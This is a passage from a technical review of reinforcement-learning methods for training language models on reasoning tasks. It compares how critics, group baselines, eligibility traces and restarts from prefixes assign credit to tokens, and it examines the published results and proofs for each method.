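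The other cause was setting λ = 0.95 in the critic's training target. As in GAE, the final reward's weight in the target shrinks with distance from the end of the answer, and is about 0.6% for a prefix 100 tokens before the end. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, the targets for nearly all prefixes therefore depend almost entirely on the critic's own later predictions, which are badly wrong at the start of training.

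Yuan and colleagues made two fixes to PPO and called the result VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO). The first, value pretraining, trains the critic before the policy changes. A fixed model writes answers, and the critic learns to predict their final rewards until its error levels off. The second, decoupled GAE, sets λ to 1 for the critic's target and keeps it at 0.95 for the policy's advantage estimates. After value pretraining, answer length no longer collapsed.

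| Method | Context length | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8,000 tokens | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 8,000 tokens | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 8,000 tokens | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 8,000 tokens | 41.9 |
| GRPO | 16,000 tokens | 38.9 |
| VC-PPO | 16,000 tokens | 48.8 |

At the shorter context length, VC-PPO raised the score from 5.6 to 41.9, a very large gain of about 36 points. The paper's main reported result, a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, compares scores from different context lengths, since the 49.0 is apparently the 48.8 from the longer one. VC-PPO beat GRPO by 6 points at the shorter length and 10 at the longer, but GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions (49.4 against 48.8).

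Pretraining the critic for too long can also hurt performance. After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain the drop at 150 steps. During pretraining, the critic's error fell quickly at first and then slowly. The researchers interpret the fast stage as the critic learning the right range of values, and the slow stage as the critic learning which tokens are better than others.

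### Bias when λ is below 1

Yuan and colleagues fixed the critic's λ at 1 and varied the policy's λ. The AIME score was 29.4 at λ = 1, 41.9 at 0.99, 41.3 at 0.95 and 34.3 at 0.9. They offer a proof that lowering the policy's λ adds no bias to the policy gradient, even with an arbitrary value function. This contradicts Schulman and colleagues, who say that an inaccurate critic biases the gradient when λ is below 1.

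Schulman and colleagues are right. The proof writes the advantage as a lambda-return minus V(sₜ) and drops V(sₜ), which is valid because V(sₜ) depends only on the prefix. But the lambda-return also contains the critic's values for later prefixes, and those depend on the chosen token. A critic that predicts 0.5 everywhere is a counterexample. At λ = 0, every token before the last has a TD error of zero, so training never improves any of the reasoning, whatever the rewards. At λ = 0.95, tokens far from the end still get almost no signal from the outcome.

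Although the general claim is false, the λ used to train the critic affects the policy's gradient only through the critic's accuracy. Training at λ = 1 aims directly at the true values, so decoupling the critic's λ from the policy's is sound.

The results also suggest that some bias is worth accepting for lower variance. Venkatraman and colleagues prefer λ = 1 in principle and used it in all their main experiments, but λ = 0.999888 clearly improved rewards on a set of reasoning puzzles. They chose this value so that the first token of an 8,192-token answer would still receive about 40% of the final signal. Comparing only 0.95 with 1 does not test values in this range.

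### VAPO

ByteDance's next system made λ depend on the length of the answer. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and set the policy's λ for an answer of l tokens to

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

The weights in GAE add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which is now a twentieth of the answer's length, so λ is 0.95 for a 400-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer. At any length, a token one-twentieth of the answer from the end receives about 37% of the final TD error, but the first token receives about two billionths. Credit for early tokens therefore still depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

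VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024. On the same base model, ordinary PPO scored 5 and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, scored 50. Three repeated runs of VAPO all peaked between 60 and 61. Yue and colleagues also removed each of VAPO's seven changes to PPO, one at a time. The three changes to the critic and to GAE mattered most. The score fell to 11 without value pretraining, to 33 without decoupled GAE and to 45 without the length-dependent λ. It fell to between 46 and 55 without any one of the other four, which were a wider clipping range for tokens whose probability rises, equal weight for every token in the batch, an extra imitation loss on correct answers, and 16 answers per prompt.

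These removals show that VAPO needs a well-trained critic, but not how much the critic adds over a group baseline, because no run replaced only the critic and kept the other changes. When Liang and colleagues compared the methods on smaller Qwen models, VAPO averaged slightly lower than DAPO, scoring 45.3 against 46.2 at four billion parameters and 47.6 against 49.3 at eight billion.

### Explained variance

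Yuan and colleagues monitored pretraining with explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's quality:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

An explained variance of 1 means the critic predicts every reward exactly, 0 means it does no better than a constant, and a negative value means it does worse. Even a perfect critic has an explained variance below 1 on unfinished answers, because the remaining tokens are still random. At λ = 1 the credit is R − V, so explained variance measures how much the critic reduces the variance of the credit.

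Explained variance is a weak guide to whether a critic can locate the important steps in an answer. Suppose half the answers in a batch are to easy prompts, which the model solves 90% of the time, and half are to hard prompts, which it solves 10% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.9 for every prefix of an answer to an easy prompt and 0.1 for every prefix of an answer to a hard one has an explained variance of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. Yet its predictions never change within an answer, and a group baseline would supply the same information. Adding 0.1 to all of a critic's predictions also leaves its explained variance unchanged, although this constant error can alter the length of the answers when λ is below 1.

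Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use the sign of explained variance to decide whether to use the critic at all. Their theorem splits the reward into the true value of the prefix plus sampling noise, and the critic's prediction into the true value plus an error independent of that noise. Let P_A be the variance of the critic's error, P_B the variance of the true values across prefixes, and N the variance of the noise. Then R − V has variance N + P_A, and R has variance N + P_B, so

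EV = (P_B − P_A) / (P_B + N)

Explained variance is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do. In that case, subtracting the critic's prediction leaves less variance than subtracting a constant. The EVPO algorithm computes explained variance for each group of answers. If it is positive, EVPO uses the critic's prediction as the baseline. Otherwise, it uses the group's average reward.

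Pan and colleagues first checked that a bad critic harms training. When they used PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, while the gradients were unusually large and the success rate was unstable. Using the average reward for the first 50 steps, or pretraining the critic for 200 steps, made learning faster. They also added random noise to a fully trained critic on FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice without falling into holes, and performance fell steadily as the noise increased.

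The main comparison added WebShop, where the model must find and buy a product that fits a description, and a set of competition mathematics problems labelled MATH. The models had seven billion parameters for mathematics and three billion for the other tasks. Each figure is a method's best success rate during training.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.139 | 0.133 | 0.025 | 0.332 |
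| PPO | 0.314 | 0.611 | 0.252 | 0.373 |
| GRPO | 0.156 | 0.234 | 0.143 | 0.379 |
| EVPO | 0.604 | 0.684 | 0.303 | 0.416 |

GRPO beat PPO only on MATH, scoring 0.379 to PPO's 0.373. The test had 32 problems with 16 attempts each, so the difference is about three answers out of 512. PPO won clearly on the other three tasks. This fits the difference between mazes and trees, since many sequences of moves in the two grid games lead to the same position. EVPO scored highest on all four tasks, and zero worked best among the thresholds tested from −0.2 to 0.2.

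The guarantee behind the switch applies to the true explained variance, but the algorithm uses an estimate from a small batch. It computes this estimate from the rewards of the same answers to which it then applies the baseline, so the choice of baseline depends slightly on each answer's own reward. This violates the independence condition for an unbiased gradient, but the bias is probably small because one answer will seldom reverse the sign of the estimate.

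### Mixing the critic with the group average

Venkatraman and colleagues avoid this problem in TETHER, which mixes the two baselines instead of choosing between them:

b = (1 − ρ) × (average reward of the other answers) + ρ V(sₜ)

The weight ρ starts at 0, so training begins with a pure group baseline. After each batch, a least-squares fit finds the ρ that would have best predicted the batch's rewards, and training uses a smoothed version of this value from the next batch onward. No answer's reward affects its own baseline. Pan and colleagues had considered such a mixture but rejected it because the best weight depends on the unknown true values. The least-squares fit can use the observed rewards instead, because they equal the true values on average.

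TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks that Venkatraman and colleagues tried, using models of about four billion parameters. Compared with the group average, it did better on a collection of reasoning puzzles (Reasoning Gym) and on formal proofs, equally well on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs (CodeIO), and worse on sudoku. The value of ρ rose highest on sudoku, even though the ordinary critic had performed worst there. The researchers suspect that the critic became accurate on sudoku only after its early errors had set the policy back.

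### Critics that see more than the policy

A critic is needed only during training, so its input can combine the prefix with information that the policy never receives, such as a reference answer. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function.

A reference answer meets the independence condition for baselines because it does not depend on which token the model chooses next. The verdict on the model's own answer violates the condition because the current token helps determine it. A critic given the verdict could output it as its prediction. R − V would then be zero at every token, explained variance would be 1, and the model would learn nothing. The condition also rules out giving the critic any error message that the model's answer produces. Self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate the predictions it makes when given extra information, can use such feedback,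 but it changes the training objective.

The privileged critic received the correct answer for Reasoning Gym, the completed grid for sudoku, and three other answers to the same prompt, with their rewards, for CodeIO. All runs used λ = 1, so the extra information could help only by reducing variance. The privileged critic outperformed the ordinary one in every setting and outperformed the group average in all three settings where the two were compared. The gain was largest on sudoku, as one would expect if having the solved grid means the critic doesn't need to solve the puzzle. These results are averages over only two or three runs per method, and the critic runs used two more eight-GPU machines than the group-average runs, so those two methods were not compared at equal compute.

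Liang and colleagues get the extra information from the training run itself. Their method, πPPO, samples eight answers per prompt. When the critic evaluates one answer, its input also includes one correct and one wrong answer from the other seven, each labeled as such. If the other seven are all correct, the input includes two of them. If they are all wrong, it includes two of them and the reference answer. This requires no additional sampling, but it makes the critic's input much longer.

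| Method | Average score, 4B model | Average score, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| GRPO | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| πPPO | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| πPPO with only the reference answer | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| πPPO without the verdicts | 44.1 | 48.8 |

The scores are averages over five sets of competition problems. Most of the gain disappeared when the critic was given only the reference answer, or the other answers without their verdicts. It also disappeared when both examples had the same verdict, so the gain seems to come from the contrast between a success and a failure. The improvement remained with much smaller critics. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic paired with the four-billion-parameter model reached an explained variance of 0.655, against 0.446 for PPO's full-sized critic, and the model's average score was 47.8.

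Other answers to the same prompt help a real critic because comparing a derivation with a correct one is easier than checking it unaided, and because fresh answers show what the changing policy currently does. Liang and colleagues describe the benefit as information that the prefix lacks, but this cannot be quite right for a fixed policy. The other answers are independent samples, so they add no information about how this answer will end beyond what the prompt, the prefix and the model's probabilities already determine, and an ideal critic would gain nothing from them. Venkatraman and colleagues similarly note that extra context can help in practice even when it contains no new information.

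In the most informative test for credit assignment, Liang and colleagues restarted generation from many prefixes, sampled 256 continuations from each, and compared the average reward with the critics' predictions. Near the end of an answer, πPPO's mean squared error was about 0.05 and PPO's about 0.15. They also compared predicted and sampled changes in value from one reasoning step to the next. For the two kinds of step that made up about 90% of the sample, the correlation was near zero for PPO's critic and about 0.2 for πPPO's. Sampling error explains some of the low correlations, since the difference between two averages of 256 outcomes can have a standard error of up to 0.044. Even so, PPO's critic predicted much of the variation in rewards but gave almost no indication of which steps had raised or lowered the chance of success.

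### Credit from the difference between two predictions

At λ = 1, a critic's errors only add noise to the credit. If the true value is 0.5 and the critic's predictions have a typical error of 0.1, the mean squared credit rises only from 0.25 to 0.26. At λ = 0, the credit for a step is the difference between two predictions. If their errors are independent, the difference has a typical error of 0.14, much larger than a true change of 0.05. Credit at λ = 0 therefore needs either a much more accurate critic or steps that change the value a lot.

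*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) divides an answer into segments at the points where the model calls a tool. In the first segment, the model writes the call, such as a search or a calculation. In the second, it reads the result and writes a short extract that replaces the raw output. In the last, it gives the final answer. If the model makes several calls, the first two segments repeat for each one. The critic predicts the chance of success at each boundary, and every token in a segment receives the change in that prediction from the start of the segment to its end. Tokens in the final segment receive the reward R minus the last prediction.

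For example, suppose the critic predicts 0.4 at the start, 0.8 after a search finds the right document, and 0.3 after the model copies the wrong date from it. The final answer is then wrong and earns a reward of 0. At λ = 0, the search receives +0.4, the extraction −0.5 and the final answer −0.3. At λ = 1, they would receive −0.4, −0.8 and −0.3, so the good search would be penalised in this answer and credited properly only on average over many answers.

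Kumar and colleagues, at Microsoft, pretrain the critic in their method, CARL, on the original model's answers, some written with tools and some without. The critic's explained variance was 0.52 after pretraining and 0.79 at the end of policy training. CARL pulled ahead of PPO with token-level credit only after the explained variance passed 0.60, at about step 100 for the seven-billion-parameter model and step 150 for the three-billion one. Before that, the two methods performed about equally because the critic's errors were still large relative to the changes in value. Even the trained critic often got the direction of a change wrong. Its prediction rose after only 79.4% of successful extractions and fell after only 72.1% of those that lost an answer the tool had found.

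On three question-answering benchmarks that require searching, CARL averaged 42.2% with the larger model, against 35.5% for PPO. It also made fewer unnecessary tool calls. On questions that the original model could sometimes answer without tools, CARL used a tool 38.6% of the time and PPO 82.6%, and CARL's answers were more accurate (87.0% against 77.2%). Kumar and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of credit assignment, because CARL also replaces raw tool output with the model's extract of it.

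Their λ experiment is better evidence because it kept the segments fixed and changed only how credit was assigned. With the smaller model, the average score over five benchmarks was 48.0 at λ = 0, 48.1 at λ = 0.1 and 40.9 at λ = 1. A critic can estimate values much more easily for at most 15 segments, each with a large effect on the context, than for thousands of tokens of continuous reasoning.

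## Eligibility traces without a critic

An eligibility trace passes each TD error back to earlier tokens, and TD errors normally come from a critic. Since accurate critics for text are hard to train, some researchers have kept the trace and dropped the critic. GRPO-λ, the method of Parthasarathi and colleagues, does this by using GRPO's group advantage in place of every TD error. (The similarly named λ-GRPO, from *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), is a different method, based on the claim that plain GRPO already contains a hidden step-level reward.)

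### From traces to position weights

GRPO-λ starts from the trace form of the policy gradient, Σᵤ δᵤeᵤ, where eᵤ is the decaying sum of the log-probability gradients of all tokens up to u. It replaces each δᵤ with the answer's group advantage A, including GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A is the same at every position, so it comes out of the sum. Write gⱼ for ∇log π(aⱼ | sⱼ), x for γλ and T for the answer's length. Without clipping, the gradient is

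A Σᵤ (gᵤ + xgᵤ₋₁ + x²gᵤ₋₂ + …)

Token j appears in its own trace with weight 1, in the next token's trace with weight x, and so on to the end of the answer. Collecting these terms gives

A Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ, where wⱼ = 1 + x + … + xᵀ⁻ʲ = (1 − xᵀ⁻ʲ⁺¹)/(1 − x)

This is GRPO's gradient with each token multiplied by a number that depends only on its distance from the end. For x = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the first token's weight is about 100 and the last token's is 1. Most of the drop comes in the last 300 tokens, where the weight falls from 95 to 1. The weight wⱼ does not depend on which tokens are relevant, although Parthasarathi and colleagues describe the method as carrying the reward back to the relevant tokens.

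The four-step example shows the problem. The table uses λ = 0.5. It omits the division by the standard deviation, so A is also 0.5.

| Step | TD error | GAE credit | GRPO-λ credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| 2. Finds the substitution | +0.4 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 3. Makes a sign error | −0.6 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4. Repairs it and finishes | +0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The sign error now gets more credit than its repair, and restating the problem gets the most. This happens because A estimates R − V(s₀), the sum of all the TD errors in the answer, and GRPO-λ inserts this sum at every position, counting the outcome once per token. A critic that always predicted V(s₀) would put the whole sum at the last token, and the trace would favour the final tokens instead.

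The substitution also changes what λ does. In GRPO-λ, setting λ = 0 gives every token equal credit, and setting λ = 1 gives token j a weight of T − j + 1.

Uniform credit is noisy but correct on average, and position weights only partly preserve this. If the weights were fixed numbers, each token's expected contribution would be its correct contribution times wⱼ. But wⱼ depends on the answer's length, which the tokens determine. A token choice that tends to lengthen the answer therefore changes the size of its own credit, so the method no longer follows a fixed reweighting of the true gradient.

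### The bias lemma

Parthasarathi and colleagues motivate the method by arguing that GRPO's baseline gets worse along the answer, because the group average estimates the value of the prompt and not of later prefixes. Their lemma bounds the gap:

V(s₀) − V(sₜ) ≤ the probability that the answer has ended before token t

The proof splits the expected reward into a part from answers that have already ended and a part from answers still in progress. The second part depends on the average value of all prefixes the model might have reached by then, but the proof uses the value of one particular prefix instead. The bound therefore holds for the average value but can fail for an individual prefix. In the four-step example, the value falls from 0.5 at the prompt to 0.3 after the sign error, whereas the lemma implies that it can't fall if no answer ends that early.

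The gap also does not bias the gradient, since V(s₀) is a valid baseline at every token. Parthasarathi and colleagues added the bound to the advantage as a correction, but this did not help. With an exact correction, the error at each position would be R − V(sₜ). The errors after token j would then average to zero whatever token j was, so using a trace to pass them back would only add noise to that token's credit.

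### Opposite weights, similar gains

Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, each on four sets of mathematics problems. They sampled eight answers per prompt and limited answers to 256 tokens, or 768 for the largest model. GRPO-λ's average score across five benchmarks and the four training sets was higher than GRPO's by 1.2 and 2.8 points on the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, 5.8 on the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.2 on the 7-billion-parameter model. The abstract's 4.5-point gain for the largest model comes from a single training set. The gains on the other three were 3.5, 0.4 and 0.1 points.

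Another variant, called "weight", drops the trace and multiplies the ordinary loss of the token at position t, counting from zero, by 1 + x + … + xᵗ. This weight grows from 1 at the first token towards 100 at late tokens, the reverse of the trace variant. The algorithm listing contains the same sum, along with a factor between 1 and 1.27 that depends on the tokens' probabilities. The following percentages are the published benchmark scores averaged over the four training sets.

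| Model | GRPO | Trace, λ = 0.99 | Weight, λ = 0.99 | Trace, λ = 0.98 | Weight, λ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 34.5 | 31.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 36.7 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 30.1 |

If the trace variant works because it strengthens early tokens, a variant that strengthens late tokens should work less well. At λ = 0.99, the two gained almost equally. At λ = 0.98, the late-token variant did worse and scored below GRPO on both models, so position may have some effect. But Parthasarathi and colleagues found that the two variants reached similar rewards during training at both settings, which suggests that their gains have a common cause.

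This inference assumes that the code follows the printed formula. *Beyond Uniform Credit Assignment* (Mou, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight variant with a sum from the token to the end of the answer. With this sum, the two variants are identical on a fresh batch, so similar gains would not be evidence about position.

Both variants make the gradient larger. In a full 256-token answer at λ = 0.99, the weights average about 64. Training with either GRPO or GRPO-λ rescaled any gradient with a norm above 1.0, but this limits only the largest gradients. The weights also leave the penalty for drifting from the original model unchanged. With the reward term 64 times as large, the penalty's coefficient of 0.04 is roughly equivalent to 0.0006 in ordinary GRPO. Parthasarathi and colleagues observed more drift with GRPO-λ and suggest that it may have helped learning. They report no GRPO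 run with a weaker penalty or a larger learning rate, which would have tested this.

GRPO-λ also raised every advantage below −0.1 to −0.1, to stop wrong answers from pushing the model too far. The GRPO runs had no such floor. With rewards of 0 and 1, the floor changes how much the model learns from each prompt, because the expected gradient depends on the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers. Shifting both by the same amount only changes the baseline. Without the floor, the gap is about 3.0 when either one or seven of eight answers are correct. The floor reduces it to 2.7 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Training therefore concentrates on hard prompts, which could raise benchmark scores without any change in how credit is divided among tokens.

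### S-trace

Mou and colleagues compared GRPO with GRPO-λ without the floor, using Qwen3 models and answers of up to 2,048 tokens (3,072 for the largest model). They also introduced two methods of their own. P-trace keeps the group advantage and the decaying trace, but changes how the trace handles stale batches. If rⱼ is the ratio of token j's new probability to its old one, its weight in P-trace before clipping is

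rⱼ + xrⱼ₊₁ + x²rⱼ₊₂ + …

A token's weight therefore includes the ratios of the tokens after it. On a fresh batch every ratio is 1, and the sum is again wⱼ. At λ = 0.9, the setting in the main experiments, every token except the last 21 has a weight between 9 and 10, so P-trace on a fresh batch is almost exactly GRPO with a gradient ten times as large. The experiments used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient and so largely cancels a constant factor. This fits the finding that P-trace learned about equally fast at λ = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

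S-trace adds a rule that only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each answer, where the model was least certain what to write next, enter the traces of later tokens. Every token's own gradient still has a weight of 1. On a fresh batch, each selected token has a total weight of about 10 and each other token has 1, so the selected tokens hold about 71% of the batch's weight.

Entropy, unlike position, has some bearing on credit. A token the model gave 99% probability can't have an advantage larger than 0.01 in either direction, because the alternatives are too rare to move the average value far from that token's value. But entropy only indicates where a choice could have mattered, not whether it was good. If the sign error in the correct answer is among the selected tokens, S-trace rewards it about ten times as strongly as an unselected token.

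The following scores are pass@16, the percentage of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. They are averaged over five benchmarks for the two smaller models and six for the largest.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.9 | 49.0 | 54.6 |
| GRPO-λ, λ = 0.9 | 36.9 | 52.2 | 55.5 |
| GRPO-λ, λ = 0.99 | 39.7 | 49.2 | not reported |
| P-trace, λ = 0.9 | omitted (unstable) | 49.9 | not reported |
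| S-trace, λ = 0.9 | 40.4 | 52.2 | 57.6 |

S-trace beat GRPO by 0.5 points on the smallest model, 3.2 on the middle one and 3.0 on the largest. It beat the better setting of GRPO-λ by 0.7 points on the smallest and 2.1 on the largest, and tied with it on the middle one. The gains on the smaller models depend on few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so solving one more raises a five-benchmark average by 0.67 points, which is more than S-trace's lead over GRPO at 1.7 billion parameters. At four billion, four extra problems on the AMC, another American mathematics contest, account for 2 of the 3.2 points. Without the floor, GRPO-λ lost to GRPO on the smallest model at both settings. This is consistent with the floor having produced part of the original gains, though the models and training data also differed.

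Mou and colleagues attribute S-trace's advantage over P-trace to its lower variance. They estimate that a trace adds variance to GRPO's gradient at token t in proportion to x² + x⁴ + … + x²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, and that keeping only a fraction ρ of the tokens, here one fifth, multiplies the added variance by ρ. The derivation assumes that the rule selects tokens at random and that the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated. But when Mou and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter model with the same expected number of tokens selected at random, it scored 47.0, below both GRPO and P-trace. Lower variance therefore can't be the main explanation, and the comparison better supports the view that extra weight on uncertain tokens helps.

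### Clipping and credit

These methods also differ in what they clip, which can affect learning even when they assign the same credit. GRPO clips a token according to its own probability ratio. GRPO-λ uses a product of the ratios of the current and earlier tokens, with exponents that decay by a factor of λ per token. If every token has become 0.5% more likely, each token's own ratio is 1.005, but at λ = 0.99 the product approaches 1.65, far above the usual limit of 1.2. GRPO-λ then discards that position's update for every token in its trace. On the four-billion-parameter model at λ = 0.99, GRPO-λ's share of clipped tokens was at one point nearly 24 times that of P-trace. Mou and colleagues think this clipping kept GRPO-λ stable but slowed its learning.

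P-trace has nearly the opposite effect. When a token's own ratio leaves the margin, the token loses only its own term, about a tenth of its weight at λ = 0.9. Terms from later tokens still change its probability if their ratios are within the margin. Mou and colleagues present this as saving useful signals that clipping would discard, but it also weakens the limit on how far training can move a token's probability on one batch. That could explain why P-trace and S-trace reached GRPO's plateau in only about half as many training steps on the four-billion-parameter model, and why P-trace had the gradient surges that made it unstable on the smaller model. S-trace, which exempts only a fifth of the tokens from clipping in this way, remained stable.

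GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) is a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers. It uses one ratio per answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Mou and colleagues classify it as an eligibility-trace method with uniform credit because differentiating this ratio gives every token the same weight. On a fresh batch, GSPO has the same gradient as GRPO, so it assigns no finer credit. The two methods differ only in how they correct and clip stale updates.

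Taking one gradient step per batch would separate the effect of clipping from that of the token weights, because clipping would never apply and any remaining difference between methods would come from the weights. Mou and colleagues instead split each batch into four mini-batches, so three of every four steps used answers from an older version of the model. Another control would be GRPO with the gradients of high-entropy tokens multiplied by ten, which is almost the same as S-trace on a fresh batch.

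### Errors that differ between positions

If the error is constant within an answer, every token's credit has the same sign, whatever the decay or the selection rule. A trace can single out the sign error only if the errors themselves differ between positions, as the true TD errors do. A sufficiently accurate critic can supply such errors, and so can rewards that arrive during the task, for example when a coding agent passes one test early and another twenty turns later. Kazemnejad and colleagues use neither and instead obtain the errors by restarting the model from intermediate prefixes.

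## Estimating values by restarting from a prefix

To restart an episode from the middle, a trainer must restore the exact state at that point. This is usually impossible on a physical robot and takes work in a simulator. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a method that branches from states it has already visited, saves each simulated robot's joint positions and velocities, the state of the random-number generator, and various counters and running statistics. For Atari games, it saves the emulator's state, the recent frames and the record of lost lives. Restarting from a text prefix requires only the stored tokens, because they are the state.

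*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) described a version of this idea, called "vine", before it was used in language models. The program plays some complete episodes, returns to some of the states it visited, tries several actions from each, and plays on after every action. Using the same random numbers in all branches makes the comparison between actions less noisy. Schulman and colleagues note that vine estimates advantages much more accurately than ordinary sampling but needs far more simulator calls. With a single run per game, vine scored higher than ordinary sampling on two of seven Atari games, lower on four and the same on one, so better estimates did not reliably produce better policies.

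### VinePPO

VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, keeps PPO's update and replaces the critic with restarts. The trainer first cuts an answer into steps, at line breaks for grade-school problems and also at punctuation for competition problems. If a step of a competition answer is still longer than 100 characters, the trainer cuts it further, for example at an equals sign. From each boundary sᵢ the current model writes K new continuations, nine by default, and their average reward estimates the value:

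V̂(sᵢ) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

Every token in a step then receives the change in estimated value across that step, V̂(sᵢ₊₁) − V̂(sᵢ). For the last step, the answer's actual reward replaces V̂(sᵢ₊₁). The trainer discards the continuations after counting the successes.

The average reward of K fresh continuations equals the true value in expectation, so the estimated gradient is unbiased for any K, even 1. But a critic's errors can persist no matter how many answers the trainer samples.

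In the four-step example, nine continuations from each prefix might give the following counts. The bare prompt has four successes in nine.

| Step | Successes after the step | Estimated credit | True credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 5 of 9 | +0.11 | 0 |
| 2. Finds the substitution | 8 of 9 | +0.33 | +0.4 |
| 3. Makes a sign error | 3 of 9 | −0.56 | −0.6 |
| 4. Repairs it and finishes | answer correct | +0.67 | +0.7 |

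The sign error gets most of its blame, although restating the problem gets some credit by chance.

### Testing PPO's critic against restarts

Kazemnejad and colleagues used the same technique to test PPO's critic. They took answers by DeepSeekMath 7B to competition problems from MATH and sampled 256 continuations from each step boundary. The average of 256 rewards has a standard error of at most 0.03, so they treated it as the true value. The critic was biased, often giving high values to prefixes from which the model nearly always failed and low values to prefixes from which it nearly always succeeded. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65% during training, while the share for estimates that averaged nine continuations was between 70% and 90%.

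The second figure implies that most prefixes had true values near 0 or 1, where the continuations almost always agree. If the true value is 0.5, the average of nine continuations can't come within 0.05 of it, since the closest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9.

In another test, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the critic did little better for most of training. Yet its explained variance, measured here against the sampled values, was between 0.7 and 0.9. Some of the critic's mistakes matter little, because they confuse steps of nearly equal value. The critic's errors grew towards the end of the answer, while the errors of the sampled estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had memorised values for early steps,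 which resemble its training data, and could not generalise to the more varied later ones.

### Training results

The training experiments used RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, each on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in all four cases, ahead of PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and its lead was larger on MATH. It also reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy. Each VinePPO update took longer than a PPO update, but VinePPO needed fewer updates to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH.

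| Model | Seconds per update, PPO | Seconds per update, VinePPO | Reduction in updates | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent with one another. For the smaller model, the average update times imply a reduction of about 1.9 times, not 3.0. Raising K from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved the smaller model's accuracy and shortened the time needed to reach a given accuracy.

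By the published formulas, the PPO and VinePPO runs differ in λ as well as in how they estimate values, although Kazemnejad and colleagues say that only the value estimation differs. The search over PPO's settings selected λ = 1, which uses the observed outcome, while VinePPO's difference between successive values corresponds to λ = 0. VinePPO's gain could therefore come from better values, from replacing the observed outcome with an average over several continuations, or from both. A run with sampled values and λ = 1 would separate the two effects.

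These models are old, and the experiments limited answers to 1,024 tokens, less than a twentieth of DeepSeek-R1's average answer length on AIME. In the closest follow-up, *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared their method with VinePPO on short answers, using the accuracy reported in the original VinePPO paper. They left VinePPO out of their experiments on longer reasoning because they considered it too slow to be practical. The evidence for long reasoning comes from methods that are based on the same idea but need less compute.

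### The cost of precision

A reward of 0 or 1 has variance V(1 − V), so the average of K continuations has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/K). With V = 0.5 and K = 9, this is 0.17. A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is 0.24. The true change in value at a step is usually smaller than that. In a 20-step answer to a prompt that the model solves half the time, the squared changes in value add up to 0.25 on average, so a typical change is √(0.25/20), or about 0.11.

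Reducing the standard error of a difference to 0.05 takes 2 × 0.25/0.05² = 200 continuations per prefix. A 20-step answer has 20 prefixes to restart from, counting the bare prompt, so it needs 4,000 continuations. On average, each is just over half as long as a complete answer, so together they are as long as 2,100 complete answers. If an answer has 10,000 tokens, measuring the credit of its steps requires generating about 21 million tokens.

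Training doesn't need this precision for each step, since errors average out over many answers. But the trainer could use the same tokens for more answers with uniform credit. Nine continuations from each of the 20 prefixes use about as many tokens as 95 complete answers. If the values stay near 0.5, the continuations reduce the mean squared credit from 0.25 to about 0.07, less than a factor of four. Averaging the gradient over 95 more answers would reduce its variance far more.

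VinePPO could still save time because the continuations need no gradient computation and generating many short texts at once is fast. MATH answers have about eight steps, so the continuations were about 40 times as long in total as the answers, but updates took only two to five times as long. Sampling noise is also small where the outcome is nearly certain, as it was for most prefixes in these experiments. Neither advantage is assured for long answers to problems at the limit of a model's ability. A critic, or a process reward model trained on restarts, spreads the computation over many prefixes by generalising to new ones.

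### Segments

Guo and colleagues reduce the computation by restarting from fewer places. SPO-chain, their method for short answers, divides the answer into segments that each contain about five uncertain tokens, which are tokens the model gave a probability below 0.9. A token the model was confident about can hardly change the value, so restarting both before and after it would waste computation. In one example, the model multiplies the price of a maple tree by 600, the number of pine trees, instead of by 24, and the 6 in 600 is an uncertain token.

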